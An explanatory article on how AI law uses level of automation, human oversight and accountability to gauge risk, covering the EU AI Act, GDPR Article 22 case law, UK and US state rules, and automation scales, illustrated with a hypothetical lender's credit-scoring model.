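# Accountability, human oversight and level of automation as measures of risk in AI regulation

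## What automation, oversight and accountability mean in AI law

AI regulation sets rules on who may build and use artificial intelligence, for what purposes and under what conditions. Many of these rules grow stricter as the possible harm grows, so lawmakers need a way to tell dangerous uses from harmless ones. They often look at the level of automation, human oversight and accountability. The level of automation is how much of a task, and which parts of it, a machine carries out without a person. Human oversight means that someone is prepared and able to notice problems and intervene. Accountability means that someone has a duty to explain and justify what happened, and that someone else can judge it and impose consequences. The European Union's AI Act draws on all three, as do data protection law, transport rules and official guidance in countries such as the UK, Canada and Singapore,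 in varying combinations.

Automation concerns what a machine does, oversight concerns what a person can change, and accountability concerns who must answer to whom. People tend to confuse the three. A highly automated system can still have accountability, as when the operator of a driverless train must answer for every accident. Human oversight doesn't guarantee accountability, because an office can have a person approve every form without making anyone answerable for the decisions.

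A hypothetical lender uses a model to score 10,000 loan applications a month and recommend approval or refusal for each. The model gets 2% of them wrong, or 200 a month, meaning that a careful assessor with the whole file would have made the opposite recommendation. A clerk signs off each recommendation before the applicant is told the result. One clerk doing this full time, about 160 hours a month, would have a little under a minute for each file.

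The level of automation is high here because the model does all the assessing and a person only releases the result. Whether there is any oversight depends on whether the clerk sees more than a score, whether she has the authority to disagree, and whether a minute is long enough for her to find a reason to. Even if all three conditions are met, an applicant among the 200 may still not know who has to explain the refusal or correct it.

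The lender could not escape the AI Act by pointing out that its model only recommends. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which sets out the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and recommendations are on the list of outputs that count. The same page separates the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. A lender that buys its model from a software firm is the deployer and the firm is the provider. A lender that builds its own is both. (With AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or making purchases in pursuit of a goal, "autonomy" has a narrower sense: how far the designer meant the agent to act without its user's involvement.)

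### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe human involvement with a spatial metaphor, placing a person "in" or "on" the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that this metaphor obscures more than it clarifies. Computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation, although the two affect a system's output in very different ways.

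Baum and Laux propose a causal test instead. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the human in the loop a gate and the human on the loop a switch.

By this test the lender's clerk is in the loop, because no applicant gets a decision until she signs, however routine signing has become. Suppose the lender changes one rule, so that decisions go out at six each evening unless she has pulled the file. She is now a human on the loop, though the model, the screen and the error rate are unchanged. This is one step up on the numbered scales that engineers use to grade automation, but in practice it reverses what happens when the clerk does nothing. If she is off sick, lending stops under the old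 rule, while under the new one decisions still go out, including all the mistaken ones.

For people on the loop, Baum and Laux also distinguish types of involvement by timing. In synchronous involvement, the person can step in before a particular decision takes effect. Even a weekly review is synchronous if nothing takes effect until the review is over. In asynchronous involvement, the person reviews past decisions and corrects the system's future behaviour, as when a manager at the lender reads last month's refusals and adjusts the cut-off score. In anticipatory involvement, someone sets limits before the system runs and revises them in light of how it behaves, as when a credit committee forbids the model to use postcodes and revisits the ban each year. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as ordinary design instead. Baum and Laux suspect that anticipatory control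 will matter most for AI agents, which may act too fast and too often for anyone to watch.

A weakness of the test is that its result depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, reroutes by itself unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. For braking, the driver has at most an anticipatory role, through settings such as the trigger distance. There is therefore no useful answer to whether the car as a whole has a human in the loop. The lender can also choose where to draw the boundaries. If its software discards incomplete applications before they reach the clerk, decisions on the files she sees need her approval, but she has no part in the others. A lender that wanted to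 look careful would describe only the files she sees.

Oversight also requires more than being in the right place. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a process consciously and to intervene where necessary so as to reduce the risks substantially. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough. They conclude from their definition that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, since someone whose action the process needs in order to run is, in that capacity, part of the process. A clerk who clicks "approve" 10,000 times without exercising judgement is therefore in the loop but oversees nothing. On their reading, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, seems from its wording to require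 a human step that a decision must pass through, while Article 14 of the AI Act, on the effective oversight of high-risk systems, requires a person who is ready to intervene.

Not everyone uses the words this way. The ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019, which are among the policy documents Koulu (2020) examines in *Human Control over Automation*, treat a human in the loop as one means of oversight. The others are a human on the loop and a "human in command", who can decide whether and when to use the system. On that usage, a clerk who reads a file properly and refuses to sign is overseeing. Much of the disagreement is about wording, since Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, though they want safeguards when that happens, such as a separate overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions. Their warning about rubber-stamping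 applies on either usage, because a required signature is not evidence that anyone used judgement.

They also distinguish a person's causal position from how that person thinks. In complementary intelligence, the human could have reached the same judgement by independent means. In hybrid intelligence, the system is part of how the human thinks, who could not have formed the same judgement without it. An example is a surgeon who views the tissue through an augmented-reality overlay. Most cases fall somewhere between. A clerk who reads the payslips before looking at the score is near the complementary end. After two years of seeing mostly scores, she may have moved towards the hybrid end, which would leave her less able to catch the model's mistakes independently.

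### Accountability as a duty owed to someone

The standard account of accountability comes from public administration and predates the current AI debate. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted to establish whether EU institutions suffered from the "accountability deficits" that critics complained of, but found the word "accountability" too vague. He therefore defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and defend his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or a journalist.

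Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough for accountability, while others also require at least the possibility of a sanction. Bovens takes the second view because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from giving information voluntarily. But he prefers the softer word "consequences", partly because many ombudsmen can get people redress even though they cannot punish anyone.

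The definition excludes several things that are often treated as accountability, including transparency and participation. If the lender publishes its 2% error rate on its website, it is being transparent, but it does not have to answer to any particular body. It is accountable to a financial supervisor if the supervisor can demand the figure, ask why it is not lower and impose a fine. Bovens counts consulting customers before the launch as participation, because accountability concerns conduct that has already taken place.

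The word also has a looser sense, which Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise organisations and officials. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. Documents on AI ethics mostly use the word in the virtue sense, but a promise to "be accountable" does not create a mechanism if it names no forum.

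Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, apply Bovens's definition to AI. They argue that accountability has three conditions. Both sides must recognise the forum's authority, the actor must be open to questioning from outside because answering only to oneself is not accountability, and the forum's scrutiny must limit how the actor uses its delegated power. They describe each case by seven features. In their example, a bank that uses AI (the agent) can be accountable, when granting a loan (the context), to a customer (the forum) for its creditworthiness algorithm (the range) because of discriminatory data (the standard). The customer can request an explanation (the process), which may lead to a revised decision (the implications).

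The list is useful mainly for finding what is missing. In the invented case, the agent and the range are easy to identify, but the forum, the process and the implications are missing, and the clerk's signature doesn't provide any of them.

With AI, it can also be hard to identify the accountable agent. Novelli and colleagues point to the problem of many hands. When data suppliers, developers, managers and users all contribute to an outcome, and the system itself is opaque, it may be impossible to attribute the outcome to any of them, so nobody answers for it. Conversely, many forums can apply different criteria to the same conduct, which leads to an inefficient build-up of procedures.

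Novelli and colleagues also sort accountability by its goals, which are compliance, report, oversight and enforcement. "Oversight" here means that a forum gathers evidence about the actor's conduct, which differs from a clerk monitoring a model. Which goals dominate depends on whether lawmakers use accountability proactively, by setting requirements before anything goes wrong, or reactively, by imposing consequences afterwards. They found that the draft AI Act used accountability in both ways, but mostly proactively, and did not define it.

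### From limits on automated decisions to the AI Act

European lawmakers started with automation. France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. The EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a version of this rule across the member states. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated matters such as their performance at work, reliability or creditworthiness. The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the idea. All of these rules depended on whether a person was involved, but none set out in detail what that person had to be able to do.

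The 2019 guidelines went further, listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI, the first of which was human agency and oversight and the last accountability. Koulu argued that the EU had ignored decades of research on how poorly people control automated systems in its policy documents, and that relying on human control was "insufficient and misguided". She also worried that once human oversight had become a matter of legal rights and duties, it would be much harder to ask whether it worked. The Commission published a white paper in February 2020 and a draft AI Act in April 2021. The EU adopted the final text in 2024, with human oversight among its binding requirements.

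The Act is an example of risk-based regulation, meaning rules that get stricter as the harm a system could cause increases. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) describes how lawmakers in the United States and the EU have converged on this approach, and explains what it entails. Risk regulation generally assumes that people will use the technology and aims to fix its faults beforehand. It is poorly suited to harms that are hard to quantify. It also typically lacks a way to compensate the people it fails to protect, which liability law is at least meant to provide.

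The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition doesn't mention automation, oversight or accountability, which affect risk only indirectly. If the clerk caught half of the model's errors, 100 a month would reach applicants instead of 200. A complaints process that reversed wrong refusals within a week wouldn't change the number of errors, but it would make each one less serious.

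Smuha (2025), in her introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act product safety legislation at heart. It sorts AI into categories, each with its own duties and starting date:

| Category | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Harmful manipulation; emotion recognition at work | Ban, with exceptions | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for sexual images made without consent and child abuse material |
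| High-risk uses in Annex III | Hiring, exam monitoring, creditworthiness | Strict duties for provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Medical devices, toys | Strict duties, alongside existing product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency cases | Chatbots, synthetic images | Duty to inform people or mark the output | 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Models behind chatbots | Documentation; more for "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |

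Systems outside these categories face almost no new duties. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, provide for human oversight, and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. Fines under the Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the job it does, and its level of automation matters less. A use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists the exceptions, which include systems that perform only a narrow procedural task and systems that improve the result of something a human has already finished. The lender's system does not qualify, because a system that profiles individuals stays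 high-risk whatever its role, and credit scoring is profiling. Automation and oversight also appear together among the criteria for adding new uses to Annex III. In the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, one criterion is how far a system acts autonomously and whether a human can override a potentially harmful decision or recommendation. Another, which is close to accountability, is how far existing law already offers effective redress.

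Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them only days before the deadline. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The postponement covers the Act's requirement of human oversight, which will not bind the lender before December 2027, although data protection law already does. Even after that date, the high-risk rules will apply to a private firm's existing system only if its design changes significantly. A lender that starts using its scoring model in November 2027 and makes no significant change to its design can therefore keep using it outside the high-risk rules, with the clerk's role unchanged.

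## When the law treats a decision as automated

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, data protection law sets the main European limit on a system like the lender's. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision is solely automated if no person played a real part in it. For a loan, a significant effect is easy to show because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

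If the lender's decisions meet all these conditions, it may leave them to the model only if that is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. It must tell applicants about the logic involved. When it relies on contract or consent, it must also let them give their view, contest the result and have a person review it. A lender whose staff take a real part in every decision does not have to provide these safeguards, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, including people's general right to see their data.

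Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on the word "solely", which the GDPR doesn't define. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating a human role. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The lender's clerk, who has under a minute per file and may see only a score, would probably fail this test, even though she is in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense.

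### Credit scores and drivers' accounts

The EU's Court of Justice gave its main ruling on Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

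The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges wanted applicants to be able to get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank would not have the information to do so.

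The agency may therefore still be taking an automated decision even if the lender that buys its scores employs a clerk to approve every file. "Draws strongly" covers a lender that nearly always follows the score, and presumably not one that treats it as one consideration among ten. The Court set no figure for the cases in between, so it remains unclear how much reliance is too much.

Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined what the humans in such a process do. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' contribution was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. In a related case against Ola,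 another ride-hailing company, the lower court had already treated automatic deductions from drivers' fares as automated decisions.

The Amsterdam ruling left Uber to prove that its reviewers influenced the decisions, which matters because a driver cannot find out what happened in its offices. The sums at stake have also grown, and *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links a fine of €825 million on Uber to Article 22.

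On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package of changes to EU digital laws. It justified relaxing the GDPR by the "urgent need to restore Europe's competitiveness", as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission amends GDPR to authorise wider use of personal data*. Under the proposal, a company could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The member states' first draft compromise appears to have dropped the change to Article 22, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the change. The Council presidency circulated a revised text in May 2026. In June, as the proposal moved to the European Parliament, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still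 predicted that the Council would settle for less reform than the Commission wanted. For now the existing wording of Article 22 applies.

### The UK's move from prohibition to safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

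Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C lists the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers adjust the rules by regulation, including what counts as meaningful involvement.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, explains how to apply the threshold in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where "ADM" means automated decision-making. The first step is to check whether the system makes a decision at all. A shop till that rejects a type of payment card only applies a rule that a person has already set. But a lettings platform makes a decision when it blocks a lease after weighing someone's payment history and landlords' ratings, because it is judging that person.

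To qualify, a decision must also matter enough to the person. Refusing credit or freezing a bank account can qualify, while recommending a film usually does not. When a system affects a few people badly and most people hardly at all, the ICO wants the organisation to give everyone the safeguards unless it can confidently tell the two groups apart.

The ICO then considers whether a human is sufficiently involved. The reviewer must look at the decision before it takes effect, have the discretion and authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. This applies to every decision, and spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as involvement in its decisions. The ICO's example of sufficient involvement is a manager who warns an employee about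 lateness after reviewing the records that an automated clocking-in system has flagged.

This is awkward for human-on-the-loop arrangements, because a decision can be solely automated even when a person could have stopped it. If the lender releases decisions at six each evening unless the clerk has pulled the file, she may examine 300 files carefully, but the other 9,700 applicants have still had a solely automated decision.

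Those applicants are entitled to the Article 22C safeguards. The ICO explains in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) that the lender must give them information about their own decision, not just repeat its privacy notice. It must also let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. It normally has a month to act on a request, and up to two more if the case is complex. The ICO distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before a decision takes effect and can keep it outside these rules, from human *intervention*, which an affected person can request afterwards. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, similarly notes that human review helps determine whether the rules apply and is also one of their requirements.

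The ICO has compared this standard with recruitment practice. Its research covered more than 30 employers, according to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most of these employers thought their tools only supported decisions, noting that hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

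In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. One recruitment round can therefore include some decisions that count as solely automated and others that don't, and the people who get real human attention are mostly the ones who need the safeguards least. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

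The guidance is not yet final. The ICO opened a consultation on it on 31 March 2026 and still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November. A statutory code of practice is to follow. The ICO must prepare it under regulations that came into force on 12 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). Rijo reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) that the ICO has also asked companies for evidence about AI agents to inform the code. The request covers, among other topics, who counts as responsible for the data an agent uses.

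Critics think the UK has given up too much protection. Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee in November 2025 that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated people's protections against automated decision-making". In September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee concluded that existing law leaves people harmed by AI without redress, and that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

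The committee wants stronger and clearer rules on automated decisions. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement or intervention. The ICO already takes that position in its draft. The committee also wants organisations to state when and how they use AI that can significantly affect people. This would change more, since a rejected candidate who doesn't know that software was involved is unlikely to ask for a human review. The committee makes 20 recommendations in all, by Rijo's count in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), including a dedicated AI Bill and prior approval for high-risk systems. None of them binds the government.

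### Why a reviewer does not change the AI Act's classification

In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains that a system is high-risk under the AI Act if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because adding a reviewer doesn't change the purpose.

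It would also be self-defeating for human oversight to take a system out of the high-risk class, because the Act requires oversight of systems in that class. A provider that appointed an overseer would then be free of the oversight duty, along with the duties on data quality, documentation and accuracy. A lender, for example, could use badly chosen training data as long as it employed someone to oversee the system.

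Article 6(3) does offer a way out, through four exemptions for systems whose work does not materially influence a decision. A provider needs to meet only one of them, but the Commission wants all four read narrowly. These are among its examples, slightly shortened:

| Exemption | Can qualify | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
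| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Checking a person's decision and giving a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Analysing officials' completed eligibility checks for quality control | Looking for inconsistent hiring decisions while also evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
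| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending an outcome in the particular case |

A human's role can help show that an exemption applies. If an official makes the whole assessment and the software only finds the relevant law, the official's work is evidence that the software's task is preparatory. But the amount of human work does not determine whether an exemption applies. If an official spends two hours on a file but begins from the software's recommendation, the software is not doing preparatory work in the Commission's sense.

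The third exemption gives the software a larger role. It may compare a finished human assessment with earlier ones, and someone may change the result because of that comparison. But the software may not propose a new assessment, and any change needs a "proper" human review that considers the original evidence as well as the discrepancy.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exemptions. The recruitment software in the table might otherwise have qualified as a tool that detects patterns, but it profiles the recruiters by evaluating them as individuals. The lender's model also profiles people, so it doesn't qualify either. A tool that assesses only a company's accounts falls outside this credit-scoring category, which covers only natural persons.

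The Commission also tries to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. Software that spots incomplete forms and sends them back to the applicant can qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. It does not qualify if it is one component of a system whose combined output materially influences individual decisions. The Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents that work together. So the lender could perhaps exempt a separate tool for returning incomplete loan applications, but it could not break its credit model into six small steps and claim an exemption for each.

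The provider itself judges whether an exemption applies. If it concludes that one does, it must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, but it is then exempt from the duties for high-risk systems. Authorities can ask for the assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to get around the rules. The Commission published the guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026 and still presents them as a draft, so the examples may change.

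### California, Colorado and New York City

California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing, jobs or healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

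California's standard is close to the UK's, though one of the consequences is different. A Californian business without an involved human must notify people before it uses the technology, explain its use on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the regulator removed that wording in 2025 after businesses and politicians objected. California's separate rules on discrimination at work do cover software that merely facilitates a decision, so they can apply to a hiring score that a manager properly reviews, even when the other rules don't.

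Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a broader test. It applied to systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one, which included output that assisted a person and could alter the result. The lender's model would have qualified no matter how carefully the clerk worked. The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law due to apply from January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, so it still includes systems that assist a person, but its duties are lighter. Instead of risk management programmes and impact assessments, it mainly requires notices, explanations and a chance to correct data and obtain human review.

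New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers only hiring and promotion tools whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If a score counts for 45% of a decision and an interview for 55%, the law does not apply. Employers covered by the law must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

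Few employers appear to have done so. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 of the required notices. Some of the 373 employers without a published audit may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that their managers had enough discretion to take the tool out of scope. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from a violation, and the researchers coined the term "null compliance" to describe this.

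The city did not do much better at finding violations. The department that enforces the law had received only two complaints about these tools in two years, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the right place.

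### Nominal reviewers and trivial tools

These results support the old objection that using automation as a threshold encourages organisations to add a person who does nothing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They expect most AI deployments to involve a human somewhere and so to fall outside the GDPR's "solely" test. They are right about the incentive, but they go too far in suggesting that people then have no GDPR protection, since the general rules on fairness, accuracy and access still apply. They also cite Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who argued in 2022 that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

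The law has largely settled when a decision counts as automated. The Amsterdam appeal court, the ICO and California's regulator all require more than rubber-stamping for a decision to count as human. But organisations classify their own decisions first, and usually nobody checks. Most employers in the ICO's study believed that a manager clicking on a list was making the decisions, so they were not necessarily trying to evade the rules.

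The lender also has a practical incentive to keep its token human review. Giving each of its 10,000 monthly files ten minutes of real attention would take about 1,670 hours a month, or more than ten full-time clerks. If it admitted that its decisions were automated and 200 applicants a month asked for a half-hour review, the reviews would take 100 hours, but it would also have to explain its decisions to everyone. The existing clerk works 160 hours a month and, as long as nobody looks closely, spares the lender both the explanations and the challenges. The UK's reform has made it practical to automate decisions openly, which should encourage some organisations to do so, but it has not made it burdensome to pretend that a person decides.

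The AI Act mostly avoids this problem because adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk class. Providers may still be tempted to describe a system's task as preparatory when it isn't, to avoid the high-risk class, but they must put that claim in writing and register the system, so an authority can check it. New York does not require employers to keep a similar record. If it did, Wright and colleagues could have learned which of the 373 employers had considered the law and decided that it did not apply to them.

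The law can exclude trivial tools without also exempting a credit model because someone signs off its results. The usual defence of narrow thresholds is that wider ones would catch those tools. If any contribution from a computer were enough, a lender would have to treat a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's income like a model that scores her. This is a reasonable worry, because doing so would waste effort and probably produce notices that nobody reads, but lawmakers have other ways to prevent it. The requirement of a significant effect already leaves out film recommendations. The AI Act exempts narrow procedural tasks, and California's rules exclude tools such as calculators and spreadsheets unless they replace a human decision. Canada's federal government applies its own directive to partly automated decisions as well as fully automated ones.

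Wider tests are harder to apply to tools that inform a decision without recommending one. Suppose the lender drops the score and has a language model summarise each file for the clerk, without any recommendation. The summary might save her five minutes and not change her decision. It might also leave out a recent pay rise in a few hundred files, leading her to refuse people she would have approved if she had read the originals. To find out whether the summary "materially influences" her decisions, the lender would have to give clerks a sample of files with and without the summaries and see how often the outcome changed, because examining the software or her job description wouldn't settle the question.

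## Grading and measuring how much a system does alone

Under most of the legal tests described so far, either a person took a real part in the decision or the machine made it alone. Engineers, however, have graded automation by degrees since the 1970s. Road and aviation regulators have borrowed the idea, and researchers now propose similar scales for AI agents. A scale can show differences that a yes-or-no test misses, such as whether the lender's software only scores applicants or also decides which applications anyone reads. But somebody has to place each system on the scale, often with little information beyond the maker's description.

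### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two researchers at MIT, wrote a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. They thought fully autonomous robots were still out of reach, and recommended adding modest computer help to machines that people continued to steer. To describe how a person and a computer might divide the work, they listed ten levels. Engineers usually cite the levels in a slightly later wording, roughly as follows:

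| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
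| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

The lender's system is at level 5 because no decision goes out until the clerk approves it. If decisions went out at six each evening unless she had stopped them, the system would be at level 6.

The scale works best for a single choice between options. It captures little about who gathered or interpreted the information, though a person who approves a suggestion may depend heavily on that earlier work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own range from manual to fully automatic. They wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far, arguing that automation changes what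 people do as well as replacing some of it.

Applied to the lender, assuming that its software also collects the documents and pays out the loans, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What the software does | What the clerk does | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collects credit records and payslips, discards incomplete applications | Sees only the files that remain | High |
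| Analysing it | Turns the data into a score | Reads the score | High |
| Choosing an action | Recommends approval or refusal | Approves or rejects the recommendation | Medium |
| Carrying it out | Sends the letter and pays out the loan | Nothing after signing | High |

A single score for the whole system hides most of these differences between stages. Suppose an auditor scored each stage out of ten and gave the lender 9, 9, 5 and 9, an average of 8. At a rival lender, staff collect and check every document by hand, but the model then refuses or pays applicants without anyone's approval. The auditor might score that 4, 8, 10 and 10, which also averages 8. The first lender's clerk knows only what the software shows her, while the rival has good information but nobody who can stop a bad refusal. A regulator who saw only the averages would treat the two lenders alike, although they need different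 remedies and only the rival's decisions are solely automated on their face.

Grading the system on the decision stage alone doesn't solve the problem. If the lender switched from scores to written summaries, the system would drop from level 5 to level 1 or 2 on the 1978 scale, although the clerk would still depend on software to know what was in the file.

### Levels in road and aviation rules

The best-known scale today comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which first published its levels of driving automation in 2014 and last revised them in 2021.

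| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and brings the car to safety if something fails | Need not take over |
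| 5 | As level 4, but anywhere a person could drive | Need not take over |

A car's level on the scale depends on what a person must do while the system is driving. If a person must watch the road throughout, the system is at level 2 or below. If nobody has to watch but somebody must be ready to take over when the system requests it, it is at level 3. If the system can reach a safe state without help, it is at level 4 if it works only in certain conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain, and at level 5 if it has no such limits. A robotaxi that drives itself only within one city is at level 4.

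SAE describes its levels as technical rather than legal, but some regulators have given them legal effect. California requires companies to have a permit to test vehicles with level 3, 4 or 5 technology on public roads, and its rules cite SAE's definitions. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving level 2 systems and a wider range of crashes involving levels 3 to 5.

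The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a threshold instead of SAE's numbered levels. A car is self-driving if its maker designed it to travel without anyone controlling it or monitoring it so they can step in immediately, and if it can do so safely and legally. Crossing the threshold also changes who is legally responsible for the driving.

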